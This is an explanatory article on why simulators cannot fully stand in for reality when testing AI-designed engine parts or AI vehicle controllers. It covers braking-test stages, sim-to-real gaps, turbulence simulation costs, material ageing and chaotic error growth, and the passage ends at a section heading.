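# The limits of simulating the real world for testing AI systems that design engineering artefacts or control vehicles

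## What does it mean to test an AI system in simulation?

Testing in simulation means running an AI system, or an object that an AI system has designed, in a computer model of the physical world before anyone relies on it in the real one. AI systems now design engine parts and proteins, steer cars, fly aircraft and process radio signals, and much of their testing takes place in simulation. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and a developer can repeat a rare event as often as needed. For cars, road testing alone is hardly an option. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer would have to drive an automated car for hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that it kills no more often than human drivers do. A change to the software can require new evidence.

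The *system under test* is the AI system, or the artefact it designed, whose behaviour the test should reveal. The *simulator* is the program that computes how a physical system and its surroundings would behave. Davis and Marcus describe the usual procedure in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*. The program starts from a detailed description of a situation, uses the laws of the domain to calculate the situation a short time Δ later, and repeats this step until a stopping condition holds. For a falling ball with height x and upward velocity v, each step sets x(t+Δ) = x(t) + Δ·v(t) and v(t+Δ) = v(t) − Δ·g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the program stops when x reaches zero. These equations omit air resistance, so no test with this simulator can reveal its effects.

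### A braking controller, from software to road

Take an automatic emergency brake: software that reads a car's sensors, judges whether a collision is coming and applies the brakes.

Developers of vehicle-control software can begin with *software-in-the-loop* testing, in which the real control software drives a simulated car. (An earlier stage, model-in-the-loop testing, tests only the mathematics of the controller; see *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, 2026.) *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of such a software-in-the-loop test. In both, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The test varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. The controller fails if the car gets too close to the pedestrian while still moving. In the detailed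 version, the software must find the pedestrian in simulated laser-scanner data, and the car moves as a rigid body with forces acting on it. The simplified version gives the software the pedestrian's true position and uses a simple geometric model of the car's steering and motion, which makes a test 1.8 times faster. The two versions differ in *fidelity*, which is how accurately a simulator reproduces chosen properties of the real system.

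Both versions are *closed-loop tests*, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. When the controller brakes, the car slows and the pedestrian grows larger in view more slowly. A recording of a real drive cannot respond in this way, because the car in it moves at its recorded speed whatever the controller decides.

The next kind of test, the *hardware-in-the-loop test*, runs real equipment on simulated inputs. For example, the car's own brake computer sits on a bench and receives signals from a simulator that must run in real time. *Autonomous emergency braking optimal coordination control strategy for commercial buses* describes a bench that connected the control unit of a bus's emergency brake to a vehicle-dynamics program. The unit was tested in cases where the car ahead stood still, drove more slowly or braked, and experiments with a real vehicle followed. A bench can expose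 faults outside the braking logic, such as a processor too busy to respond in time. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes a racing team that used a bench computer identical to the one in its car to try out ways of sharing the processor among programs. The team also rehearsed every planned test in simulation before each day at the track, so that it could easily notice if the car behaved differently than expected.

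The *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real case, appears once the brake goes into a real car. Even a modest error in one number can matter. Once the brakes grip fully, a car at speed v needs about v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ measures the grip between tyre and road. Suppose the same controller makes the same decisions in both cases, but the simulator uses μ = 0.9, a value for good dry asphalt, while the value on the real road is only 0.7. At 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in 10.9 metres and the real car needs 14.0 metres. With a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, the simulated car stops two metres short and the real one hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h.

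### Checking the simulator

Engineers judge a simulator by *verification*, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which checks that the equations describe reality well enough for the simulator's intended use.

Davis and Marcus give an example of a verification failure, in which one compact disc falls flat onto another from a height of one metre. It arrives at about 4.5 metres per second, and if the simulator's time step is longer than a third of a millisecond, the falling disc can be above the other at one step and below it at the next, with no collision in between. The program has the right laws of motion but solves them badly. The tyre error is a failure of validation, because a program can solve the braking equation perfectly with the wrong value of μ. The distinction matters in practice because errors of different origin can cancel. The NPARC Alliance's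 *Verification Assessment*, guidance for programs that compute fluid flow, warns that such cancellation leads to wrong conclusions at the validation stage, because the output matches the experiment despite the errors.

Validation also covers only a limited range of uses. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, a flow program cannot be validated as a whole, only for a range of applications backed by experimental data. The guidance classes results outside that range as predictions. For example, a brake simulator that matches a hundred stops on dry asphalt has not been validated for ice.

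A *credibility assessment* is a structured check that a simulator is good enough for the claim it supports. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, sets out two assessments. The first covers where the simulator's data came from and how thoroughly its makers verified and validated it. The second covers a particular set of results, including whether the simulator is suited to this use, how uncertain the results are, and whether small changes to the inputs would overturn them. A well-built simulator can pass the first and still produce results that fail the second. For cars, *Credibility Assessment for Digital Twins in Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Based on Information Entropy* applies the idea to emergency braking by a real vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 5 metres per second on dry asphalt.

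### Finished designs and continuous control

Some AI systems finish their work before testing begins, by producing a design for something like an engine part or a protein. The system under test is then the part or the protein, so the simulator doesn't need to include the AI. It does need to reproduce the hot gas, load and wear that the engine part will undergo, or the protein's folding and contact with other molecules.

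Engineers at least have time to measure an object whose form is fixed. For something as complicated as an aircraft engine's air inlet, the NPARC Alliance recommends building up the evidence from simple cases: air over a flat plate, then a shock wave meeting the slow layer of air near a surface, then a component of the inlet, then the whole inlet in a wind tunnel. The flat plate yields detailed and accurate data, but the complete inlet yields fewer data under less certain test conditions, so engineers can check the simulator most strictly on the flow that least resembles the product.

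A vehicle controller or a signal processor acts continuously, and the AI is part of the running system. To test a controller, the simulator has to reproduce how the world responds to each action, including actions that no sensible driver would take. A small error in one step changes the next observation, which changes the next action, and so on. Davis and Marcus reproduce an example from Boeing and Bräunl, who had a simulated underwater robot follow a wall in three physics engines. The robot took a radically different path in each, although all three engines used accepted methods for simulating fluids.

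Calling a simulator "high-fidelity" means little without saying what it is used to test. A signal processor, such as the part of a radio receiver that separates a message from noise, often changes nothing in the world around it. Its simulator can leave out most of the physics of motion, but must supply raw signals with realistic noise and distortion in real time. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Using simulation* says that a simulation for testing a vehicle's sensing must closely match the raw sensor data and the effects of the environment, but doesn't need a detailed model of the vehicle. For the emergency brake, a test of pedestrian detection needs realistic rain and glare but only a crude tyre model. A test of brake force needs an accurate tyre model and very little scenery.

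### Why a computer can copy software but not a road

Most of this does not apply to purely digital tasks. To test an AI system that edits code, a developer can copy the files, install the same programming language and let the system work. The copy is another instance of the environment rather than a model of it. It runs by the same rules, and the developer can restore it to its starting state afterwards. A road cannot be copied this way, so someone has to measure it and write equations for it, and both steps lose detail. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, reports that friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise all make simulated performance differ from real performance. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that restoring a software snapshot has no general physical equivalent, since a spilled liquid, for example,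 cannot be restored in the same way.

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster in some fields than in others, and that a large part of the reason is that some are easier to simulate. He begins by comparing two robotics tasks, walking and hammering. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering is much harder to learn this way, because the simulator has to get the forces and friction between hand and hammer right, and a slight inaccuracy can teach a grip that works only in the simulator. Lee quotes a robotics executive's explanation for the difference: "the floor doesn't do anything." Go, programming and mathematics are easy to simulate because exact rules define what counts as a legal move, a running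 program or a valid proof. In Lee's account, much office work is hard to simulate because it involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

Lee writes about training, but the argument also applies to testing, because a system that learns a bad grip in a simulator will also pass a test of that grip in the same simulator. The examples do not settle where a given task falls, since even a floor does something if it is wet or soft. Driving is somewhere in the middle, because the road mostly stays put, but the tyres may not grip it and pedestrians react to the car.

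Where the equations are unknown or too slow to solve, developers can use a *learned simulator*, a neural network trained on data to predict what a physical system will do. Learned simulators can also be inaccurate. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates explorable scenes from text, had a visual memory of about one minute in the preview that Zhu and Cai discuss. They note more generally that a generated scene can look coherent but fail to preserve objects that have been out of sight for long. A simulator used to test an emergency brake must preserve a pedestrian who disappears behind a parked van. Zhu and Cai also warn that an AI system may learn shortcuts that work only in the learned simulator.

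### False confidence and false alarm

A simulator can mislead a tester in two ways. *False confidence* occurs when a system passes a test in simulation that it would fail in reality, as when a simulated car stops in time only because the asphalt has been given too much grip. A *false alarm* occurs when a system fails a test in simulation that it would pass in reality. For example, if the friction coefficient μ is set to 0.7 for a road where it is actually 0.9, the simulator can report a collision that the real car would avoid.

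*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares simulated tests of a self-driving car with runs on a real track, which allows a rough estimate of how often simulation gives false alarms and false confidence. Of eight track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track. In one of them, the car braked, then kept inching forward while the pedestrian dummy paused, and hit it. The other three runs were false alarms, a rate of 37.5%. Of the runs that simulation had rated safe or marginally safe, 93.3% were safe on the track, so the rate of false confidence was 6.7%. Because the runs were few and the scenarios were picked for the purpose, neither figure is much of a guide to other cars or other simulators.

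For safety, a false alarm is a smaller problem than a false pass, although those numbers suggest the opposite. Developers investigate failures, so a false alarm usually just wastes time, though it can do more harm if they "fix" a controller that was right. A pass gives them no reason to investigate. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues likewise re-ran every failure from the less detailed simulator in the detailed one, but only a sample of the passes. In the emergency-braking scenario, 20% of the sampled passes turned out to be failures. The detailed simulator stands in for reality here, so the 20% measures disagreement between the two simulators, and both may miss some real failures.

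### Exact, useful, good enough

Discussions of simulation often conflate three claims: exact simulation is infeasible, approximate simulation is often useful, and a useful simulator may still miss the failure that matters. A person can accept any one without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

*Exact simulation* would match reality in every respect that could affect the system under test. Davis and Marcus recall Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows every force and position in nature and so can compute the whole future. They grant that perhaps anything could be simulated with infinite computing power, time and memory. Real programs have limited resources, so they have to approximate. An approximate simulator can still be accurate enough to test safety. For example, a brake simulator whose stopping distances are wrong by a centimetre still correctly predicts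 that a car will stop in time if the car has a metre to spare.

How useful an approximation is depends on the task. Davis and Marcus judge that simulation works best when the task is to predict something, complete information is available, a reasonably good theory exists, and the scales of space and time are not extreme. They were arguing against the idea that an AI could do all its everyday physical reasoning by running simulations, but their conditions also apply well to testing. A known car braking on a known dry road meets them all. Small drones are a more mixed case. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports six software faults from simulation, four of which appeared again in the field. The other two concerned the drone's virtual boundary fence and its emergency behaviour, where simulation and reality differed. Simulation was useful here because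 it found four real faults without risking a drone, but this result is not evidence that there were no others.

Testing in a useful simulator can miss a failure for two reasons: the tester may never run the case that triggers it, or the simulator may give the wrong result for that case. Davis and Marcus illustrate the first with someone standing under a scaffold on which a tool is balanced precariously. The person simulates the fall several times, sees the tool miss each time, and wrongly concludes that there is nothing to worry about. More runs, or better-chosen ones, help with the first problem but not the second. In the 2020 experiments, a scenario that left 5.85 metres between car and pedestrian in simulation left 1.94 metres on the test track, and repeating the simulation would not have revealed the difference. A mathematical proof of safety has the same weakness if it rests on the same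 model. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a scenario in which a slower car cuts in ahead. Searches in the less detailed simulator ran about 610 tests each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about half as many tests and found 129 failures on average.

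## Why can a jet engine not be simulated exactly?

The Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid, describe how gas flows around an AI-designed turbine blade. They date from the nineteenth century, and a computer can use them to calculate the flow in small time steps, just as it can calculate the path of a falling ball. An engine is much harder to simulate than a ball because its flow has features of very different sizes. The engine is several metres long, but the smallest swirls of gas near its blades can be a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and a program that computes both needs an enormous number of points.

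### How small the eddies get

The *Reynolds number* is the ratio of inertia to viscosity in a flow. Its formula is Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed of the flow, L is the size of the object and ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity divided by its density). At a low Reynolds number, viscosity damps small disturbances and the flow stays smooth. At a high one, disturbances grow into eddies, which break up into smaller eddies, and the flow is turbulent.

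*HPC Requirements of High-Fidelity Flow Simulations for Aerodynamic Applications* (Probst, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) uses ν = 1.5×10⁻⁵ square metres per second for an aircraft at take-off. At that viscosity, air moving at 300 metres per second over a blade 5 centimetres from front to back has a Reynolds number of one million. For a fan blade half a metre from front to back, it is ten million. The gas deep inside an engine is hotter and under much higher pressure, so these Reynolds numbers are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

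The smallest eddy size follows from an argument about energy. An eddy of size L and speed U carries kinetic energy of about U² per kilogram and breaks up in a time of about L/U. Energy therefore moves to smaller eddies at a rate ε ≈ U³/L, until the eddies are so small that viscosity turns their motion into heat. The only length that one can form from ν and ε is

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4),

which engineers call the Kolmogorov length. Substituting for ε gives η/L ≈ Re^(−3/4). At a Reynolds number of one million, the smallest eddies are about 32,000 times smaller than the largest, or 1.6 thousandths of a millimetre for the 5-centimetre blade. (Strictly, U should be the speed of the largest eddies and not of the whole stream, so the real ones are somewhat larger.)

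*Direct numerical simulation* resolves every eddy and uses no turbulence model. Its grid points have to be about η apart, so a cube of side L needs L/η = Re^(3/4) points along each edge and Re^(9/4) points in all. Each time step can last only about η/U, because the computation becomes inaccurate or unstable if the fluid crosses much more than one cell per step. Following the largest eddy for its lifetime L/U therefore takes about Re^(3/4) steps. The total work is proportional to the number of points times the number of steps, so it grows as Re³. Doubling the Reynolds number multiplies the work by eight, or "nearly an order of magnitude", as *Influence of the spatial resolution on fine-scale features in DNS of turbulence* (2014) puts it.

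### Near a wall, the constant matters too

These rules apply to turbulence far from any surface, but an engine has many surfaces. Gas slows to a stop at a blade's surface, and the thin layer of slowed gas beside it, the *boundary layer*, contains very small eddies. Choi and Moin estimated in 2012 how many points a direct simulation needs in this layer, and Yang and Griffin revisited their estimate in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (2020).

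Both estimates treat the surface as a flat plate of length Lx and width Lz. At a distance x from the front edge, the boundary layer has a thickness of about 0.16·x·Re^(−1/7), and the friction coefficient c, which measures how hard the gas drags on the plate, is about 0.027·Re^(−1/7), with x as the length in the Reynolds number. The friction defines a speed u = U·√(c/2), and the smallest eddies at the wall are roughly ν/u across. Choi and Moin assumed cells of about this size throughout the boundary layer. Adding up such cells along the plate gives

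N ≈ 0.000153 · (Lz/Lx) · Re^(37/14)

points, where the Reynolds number now uses the full length of the plate.

The exponent is about 2.64, compared with 2.25 away from walls. At a Reynolds number of one million, the formula gives 1.1×10¹² cells for a square plate, and supercomputers have already run larger flow simulations. The constant in front of Re^(37/14) keeps the count this low. Without it, the count would be about 7×10¹⁵, some seventy times the number of cells in the largest flow simulation of 2025.

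Yang and Griffin reduced the number further by letting the cells get larger with distance from the wall, as the eddies do, which lowers the exponent to about 2.05. Their formula has a leading term of 0.019·(Lz/Lx)·Re^(115/56) and a near-wall term, which they drop because it grows more slowly, although the two are about equal at a Reynolds number of one million. At that Reynolds number, the two terms add up to 85 billion points if each cell is as wide as the smallest eddy at that spot. When Yang and Griffin compare methods, they assume cells with 125 times that volume, which reduces the total to 0.7 billion. Estimates for the same plate therefore range from under a billion points to over a trillion, depending on how the engineer lays out the grid. For a blade, these numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because a blade is curved and its boundary layer may be smooth over part of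 its surface.

### What supercomputers have resolved

Researchers have begun to directly simulate the flow past real turbine blades. A team from the engine maker GE and the University of Melbourne ran five cases on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to the laboratory's computing facility, OLCF. The team simulated the first row of blades in a high-pressure turbine, which sits directly behind the combustion chamber, at the flow speeds of a real engine. The grid had 1.5 billion points, and each case took four to six weeks. In the case with the fastest flow, strong shock waves interacted with the wake behind the blade and caused an extra loss of energy. The runs also showed where current design tools predict the wrong amount of loss, which is useful to anyone who tests an AI's blade designs with those tools.

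The model left out the walls at the ends of the blades, which create their own flow patterns, and used a row of bars upstream to make the turbulence that a combustion chamber would make in an engine. A GE engineer called such simulations "as close to reality as you can get", which may be fair for the flow around one blade. One of the researchers said that five years earlier the team could not have simulated engine-like conditions at all.

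Simpler flows have been simulated on larger grids. OLCF's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026) reports a direct simulation with 35 trillion points, run by a Georgia Tech team on the Frontier supercomputer. The simulated region is a cube with 32,768 points along each edge and no blade or wall inside. The stated Reynolds number of 2,500 is based on a length between those of the largest and smallest eddies, so it is not comparable with a blade's. Based on the largest eddies, it would be something like 190,000, for which the Re^(9/4) rule suggests fewer than a trillion points. The team used nearly fifty times as many, partly because the cube had to hold several of the largest eddies side by side. Even on Frontier, a long run at this resolution would have taken too much computing time, so the team ran short bursts at full resolution, starting each from a longer, coarser simulation.

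A very large simulation can still be far from exact. The record for the number of cells is 100.1 trillion, reached in a simulation of rocket exhaust on the Frontier supercomputer (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*). That run measured how well the program used the whole machine. The paper analyses the flow in a smaller simulation, which had 3.5 trillion cells, represented about 1,500 rocket engines side by side, and took seven hours on a Swiss supercomputer. Each engine was 600 cells across. If the nozzles were as wide as those of SpaceX's Raptor engine, about 1.3 metres, each cell would be over two millimetres wide, far too coarse for the smallest eddies. The program also spreads each shock wave over several cells, although a real shock wave is many orders of magnitude thinner, and it treats the exhaust as an ideal gas with no chemical reactions.

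In October 2026, the computer maker Sugon and Xi'an Jiaotong University announced a simulation of 33 exhaust jets, matching the number of engines on SpaceX's Super Heavy. 陶 (2026), in *国产算力为火箭回收“拍了一部三维电影”*, calls it the largest known simulation of its kind. It has 6.774 trillion cells, according to an automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *中科曙光联合西安交大完成火箭尾焰超大规模高精度模拟* (2026). That is nearly twice the 3.5 trillion cells of the 1,500-engine simulation, but about a fifteenth of the 2025 record. The researchers used simulation because sensors fit only on the rocket's surface, where adding more of them disturbs the flow, and because firing dozens of engines again for each new arrangement of nozzles would cost too much.

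### The cost of a whole engine

Direct simulation is feasible for a single passage between turbine blades, but not for a whole engine over its working life. Simulating a whole engine might require roughly 10¹⁵ points, 10⁹ time steps for each second of flow, and 10⁴ arithmetic operations per point at each step. One second of flow would then take 10²⁸ operations. An *exascale* computer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years.

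The number of points is defensible but at the high end. According to OLCF's account of the GE work, a turbine has 10 to 14 rows of around 50 blades. Yang and Griffin's formula gives about 1.2×10¹⁴ points for 700 blades, if each side of a blade is treated as a square plate at a Reynolds number of one million and the cells are as small as the smallest eddies. Twenty fan blades, each twice as tall as it is wide and with a Reynolds number of ten million, add another 6×10¹⁴. The compressor and combustion chamber would bring the total to roughly 10¹⁵. The total would be 125 times smaller with the coarser cells that Yang and Griffin assume in their comparison.

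A billion steps per simulated second also looks right. The cells near the wall of the 5-centimetre blade would be about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a pressure wave carried along by the gas crosses a cell of that size in one or two nanoseconds. The GE team got its results at nanosecond intervals too.

The assumption about operations is too optimistic, even though exascale speed has been reached. 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, reports that a prize-winning Chinese program sustained 1.456×10¹⁸ double-precision operations a second. But that program does quantum chemistry, and memory speed usually limits flow programs long before arithmetic speed does. Wilfong and colleagues measured 18.23 nanoseconds per cell per time step on one of Frontier's processors, at double precision. About 75,600 such processors could update 4.1 trillion cells a second, if they kept up this speed.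 At that rate, one second of flow through the engine would take about 7,600 years to simulate, even though their program was four times faster than a well-optimised conventional one. The grid would not fit into Frontier's memory either, because it has ten times as many cells as the 100-trillion-cell run, which had already pushed that memory to its limits.

The table extends these estimates to 150 hours, the length of the endurance test in US certification rules for new engines.

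| Assumptions | One second of flow | 150 hours | 150 hours on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ points, 10⁴ operations per point and step | 300 years | 170 million years | 170,000 years |
| 10¹⁵ points, measured speed on Frontier | 7,600 years | 4.1 billion years | 4.1 million years |
| 125 times fewer points, measured speed on Frontier | 61 years | 33 million years | 33,000 years |

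Many questions about airflow can be answered by simulating much less than the full second in the bottom row. Gas passes a 5-centimetre blade in a fraction of a millisecond. On these assumptions, simulating a tenth of a second of flow through the whole engine would take about six years, or a couple of days on a machine a thousand times faster. Direct simulation of the airflow through a complete engine for a brief period may therefore be only a few generations of computers away.

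The endurance test is harder to simulate, both because it needs more arithmetic and because each time step starts from the result of the one before. A computer can therefore divide the space among its processors, but it can't easily divide the time. A 150-hour test, which covers only a small part of an airliner engine's life, has 5.4×10¹⁴ steps. If a future machine completed each step in a thousandth of a second, the simulation would still take 17,000 years. When Probst and colleagues looked for the shortest possible computing time per step in a simple channel flow, their faster program needed about 0.15 seconds.

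### Simulating only some of the turbulence

Engine designers mostly use methods that need less computation because they replace part of the turbulence with a formula. Of the methods in regular use, the one that needs the least computation solves the *Reynolds-averaged* equations, which describe the average flow. The velocity at a point can be written as an average plus a fluctuation, u = ū + u′. The Navier–Stokes equations contain products of velocities, and the average of u² is ū² plus the average of u′². Averaging the equations therefore leaves unknown terms that depend on the fluctuations, called the Reynolds stresses, which the averaged equations do not determine. A *turbulence model* estimates these terms using additional equations whose constants engineers have fitted to known flows.

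These models work well for flows similar to the ones they were fitted to. Probst and colleagues explain that researchers calibrated them mainly on steady flow that follows the surface, as over a wing in cruise. At take-off and landing, the flow can separate from the surface, and the standard models are not accurate enough for separated flow. Richard Sandberg, who led the Melbourne side of the turbine work, says engines have the same problem, because when a designer tries something different, nobody knows beforehand whether the model will give the right answer.

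*Large-eddy simulation* computes the large eddies and models only the small ones, which matter less because they carry little of the turbulence's energy. By a common criterion, it should resolve at least 80% of that energy. Probst and colleagues report that its predictions of the average flow often come close to those of direct simulation. Near a wall, however, even the energetic eddies are tiny, so engineers can use a further approximation for the flow there, in *wall-modelled* large-eddy simulation, or use averaged equations near the wall and resolve eddies only farther out.

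Simulating less of the turbulence directly greatly reduces the computation needed. For a short section of a wing with its flaps out, at wind-tunnel scale, Probst and colleagues needed 200,000 grid points with averaged equations, which can treat the section as two-dimensional and steady. A hybrid of averaged equations and large-eddy simulation took 27 million points and 50,000 time steps. They estimated that a large-eddy simulation resolving the flow down to the wall would need 1.35 billion points and 200,000 steps. For a full wing at take-off, that last method would take about 650 years with exclusive use of one of the largest computers of 2019.

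Wall modelling appears to provide most of the savings in computation, judging by Yang and Griffin's exponents. A tenfold rise in the Reynolds number increases the total computation about 810-fold for a direct simulation, about 520-fold for a large-eddy simulation without a wall model, and only 14-fold for one with a wall model. But the friction and heat transfer at the surface then come from the model, and the heat transfer may be exactly what the engineer needs to know about a turbine blade.

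*Vision 2030 Aircraft Propulsion Grand Challenge Problem* (Anand, Medic and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for simulating complete engines, describes how engine designers combine these methods. For fans and compressors, designers usually solve averaged equations for steady flow. Anand and colleagues call the performance predictions good, but only "for known designs" and near the conditions the machine was designed for. A blade of unusual shape from an AI system is not a known design, so this judgement does not necessarily apply to it. For turbines, designers must choose thousands of parameters, so they start with averaged equations and keep large-eddy simulation for simpler problems. The blades also have thousands of small cooling holes, and each hole adds fine detail to the grid.

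Anand and colleagues want to simulate a full engine in under a week, accurately enough to reduce or eliminate physical tests, on a timeline that runs to 2040. Researchers had already simulated whole engines by 2007, but with coarse grids and simplified geometry. Anand and colleagues estimate that a detailed model that includes the engine's internal cooling air would need 10¹¹ to 10¹² grid cells. Simulating a tenth of a second of flow would take between 100 million and a billion core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Ten seconds, enough to follow a slow change in the engine's operation, would take up to 100 billion core-hours, or more than two years on five million cores. These estimates already assume that the program approximates part of the turbulence.

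Such a simulation's errors determine whether it could replace a test, and engineers need measurements to find them. Public data exist for some isolated fans and compressors, but Anand and colleagues expect to rely on manufacturers for data on complete engines. NASA is comparing three methods on a modern high-pressure compressor: averaged equations that allow the flow to vary in time, a hybrid, and large-eddy simulation down to the wall. ALCF's *Revolutionary Insights into Turbomachinery Analysis Using Exascale Computing* lists "What level of simulation accuracy is required?" as one of the project's basic questions. A model that overestimates every blade's losses by 2% can still be used to identify the better of two blades, but it would be a poor basis for promising an airline a 1% fuel saving.

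### Burning fuel and ageing metal

The computation described so far covers only the motion of gas. In the combustion chamber, liquid fuel also breaks into droplets, evaporates, mixes with air and burns. Without chemistry, Wilfong and colleagues' program describes the gas in each cell with five quantities: density, energy and momentum in three directions. Each chemical species in the flame adds at least one more, so a model with fifty species has about eleven times as many quantities per cell, and computing the reactions adds further work.

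According to Anand and colleagues, designers usually avoid much of this by specifying the fuel spray in advance and simplifying the chemistry. These simulations predict the pattern of temperatures leaving the chamber and trends in some pollutants well. It is harder to predict soot, when a flame will go out, or whether it will relight, which may require a model of the full ring-shaped chamber.

Errors in simulating the combustion chamber carry over into the simulation of the turbine, because the gas that leaves one enters the other. Anand and colleagues list the uncertain temperature of this gas among the difficulties of turbine simulation. This temperature strongly affects *creep*, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. The rate of creep rises with the absolute temperature T roughly as exp(−Q/RT), where R is the gas constant and Q is an energy that depends on the alloy. If Q is 400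 kilojoules per mole, a plausible value for a nickel alloy, metal at 1,220 kelvin creeps nearly twice as fast as metal at 1,200 kelvin, so an error of less than 2% in the metal's temperature could make the predicted life of a blade wrong by a factor of almost two.

Creep takes thousands of hours, so no program can compute it step by step alongside eddies that last microseconds. Engineers instead take temperatures and pressures from a flow simulation and feed them into separate models of the metal. This division is sensible, but the metal also affects the flow, because blades stretch, their edges wear, and the gaps around them widen. Anand and colleagues count these changes in geometry among the unsolved difficulties. A simulation of the new engine therefore matches the real one less closely as it ages.

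Corrosion adds chemistry that depends on where the engine has flown. In the 2010s, turbine blades in Rolls-Royce's Trent 1000, an engine for the Boeing 787, corroded and cracked sooner than the company had expected. The cause was sulphidation, in which sulphur compounds attack the metal. A flow simulation can calculate how hot a blade gets and how much gas passes over it. To predict this fault, engineers would also have needed to know what was in the air, what collected on the blade, and how the alloy and its coating would react over years of flights.

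Crack growth depends on details of the individual part. Under the Paris law, a common rule for metal fatigue, a crack of length a grows in each loading cycle by an amount proportional to (S√a)^m, where S is the range of stress in the cycle and m is a constant for the material, often between 3 and 4. If m = 4, the growth per cycle is proportional to a², and the number of cycles until the part breaks is roughly proportional to 1/a₀, where a₀ is the crack's initial length. A disc that begins with a flaw of 0.2 millimetres therefore lasts about half as long as one with a flaw of 0.1 millimetres under the same loads.

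Some discs in Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, an engine for the Airbus A320neo, were made from contaminated powdered metal that could make them crack early. The company's parent, RTX, disclosed the problem in 2023, and airlines had to take hundreds of engines off their aircraft for inspection. Even a perfect simulation of the gas flowing through the engine would have given the same result for a clean disc and a contaminated one.

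## Would unlimited computing power make simulation exact?

Unlimited computing power would not make simulation exact, though it would make it possible to simulate every eddy in the flow through a whole jet engine, which now takes too much computation. The program would still have to start from the engine's real state, use equations that hold for everything that happens inside it, and predict what the people who fly and maintain it will do. A faster computer would not correct errors in any of these, and in some systems even a tiny error soon makes the prediction wrong.

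### How quickly small errors grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An error of size d becomes about d·e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, which happens at the time

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance/d).

This time is the *forecast horizon*. Better instruments reduce d, but the horizon depends on the logarithm of d, so it grows only slightly. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day, so that λ is about 0.69 per day. If forecasters know the initial wind speed to within 0.1 metres per second and can tolerate an error of 5 metres per second, their horizon is 5.6 days. Instruments ten times better extend it to 9 days, a gain of 3.3 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 3.3 days, so instruments a million times better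 than the first set would add about 20 days.

Computers also round numbers, and rounding errors grow in the same way. Unlimited computing power would solve that problem, because the program could carry as many digits as it needed, but it would not make measurements such as thermometer readings more precise.

In turbulence, errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones, because small eddies turn over faster. The rate at which energy passes from larger eddies to smaller ones, ε ≈ u³/ℓ, is the same for eddies of every size ℓ, where u is the eddy's velocity. The turnover time ℓ/u is therefore proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Suppose that an error in eddies of one size spoils the prediction of eddies twice as large after roughly one turnover of the larger eddies. If the largest eddies take an hour to turn over, the last step takes 60 minutes, the one before it 38 minutes, the one before that 24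 minutes, and so on. These times add up to 2.7 hours at most, however small the eddy in which the error began. Measuring every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size would extend the prediction to 99% of that limit.

Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) describes it as the upper limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the atmosphere. The figure of 2.7 hours is only an illustration, because the series stops at the Kolmogorov length in a real fluid and the largest weather systems follow a somewhat different law.

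Chaos is negligible in many tests. When a car brakes in a straight line, a 1% error in simulated tyre grip changes the predicted braking distance by about 1%. A controller that keeps a car in its lane measures and corrects each deviation, so small errors can shrink. Chaos matters more for gusts, turbulent gas, tumbling debris and dense traffic.

### The state that nobody measures

A simulator needs a complete description of the world to start from. Davis and Marcus (2014) stress this requirement in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, while discussing the theory that people predict physical events by running something like a physics engine in their heads. Nobody can supply a complete description of a real object. A litre of air contains about 2.7×10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Engineers can usually work with averages like temperature and pressure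 instead, but they also lack much larger details, such as how far a blade's thickness differs from the drawing, how much a tyre has worn since its last inspection, or how the wind is blowing behind the next building. Finding every small flaw inside a metal disc could require cutting it up.

The usual remedy for unknown quantities is *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which the program draws their values at random from a plausible range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. Davis and Marcus describe an experiment in which people judged whether a tower of blocks would fall. The people's answers were consistent with a model that used correct mechanics but treated each block's position as uncertain. Davis and Marcus object that this model allowed for errors in the blocks' position but not in their orientation or shape.

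The same objection applies to engineering tests, because a Monte Carlo simulation varies only what somebody thought to vary. If an engine maker runs a million simulations that all assume clean metal, none will show what happens to a contaminated disc.

### When the equations stop describing the fluid

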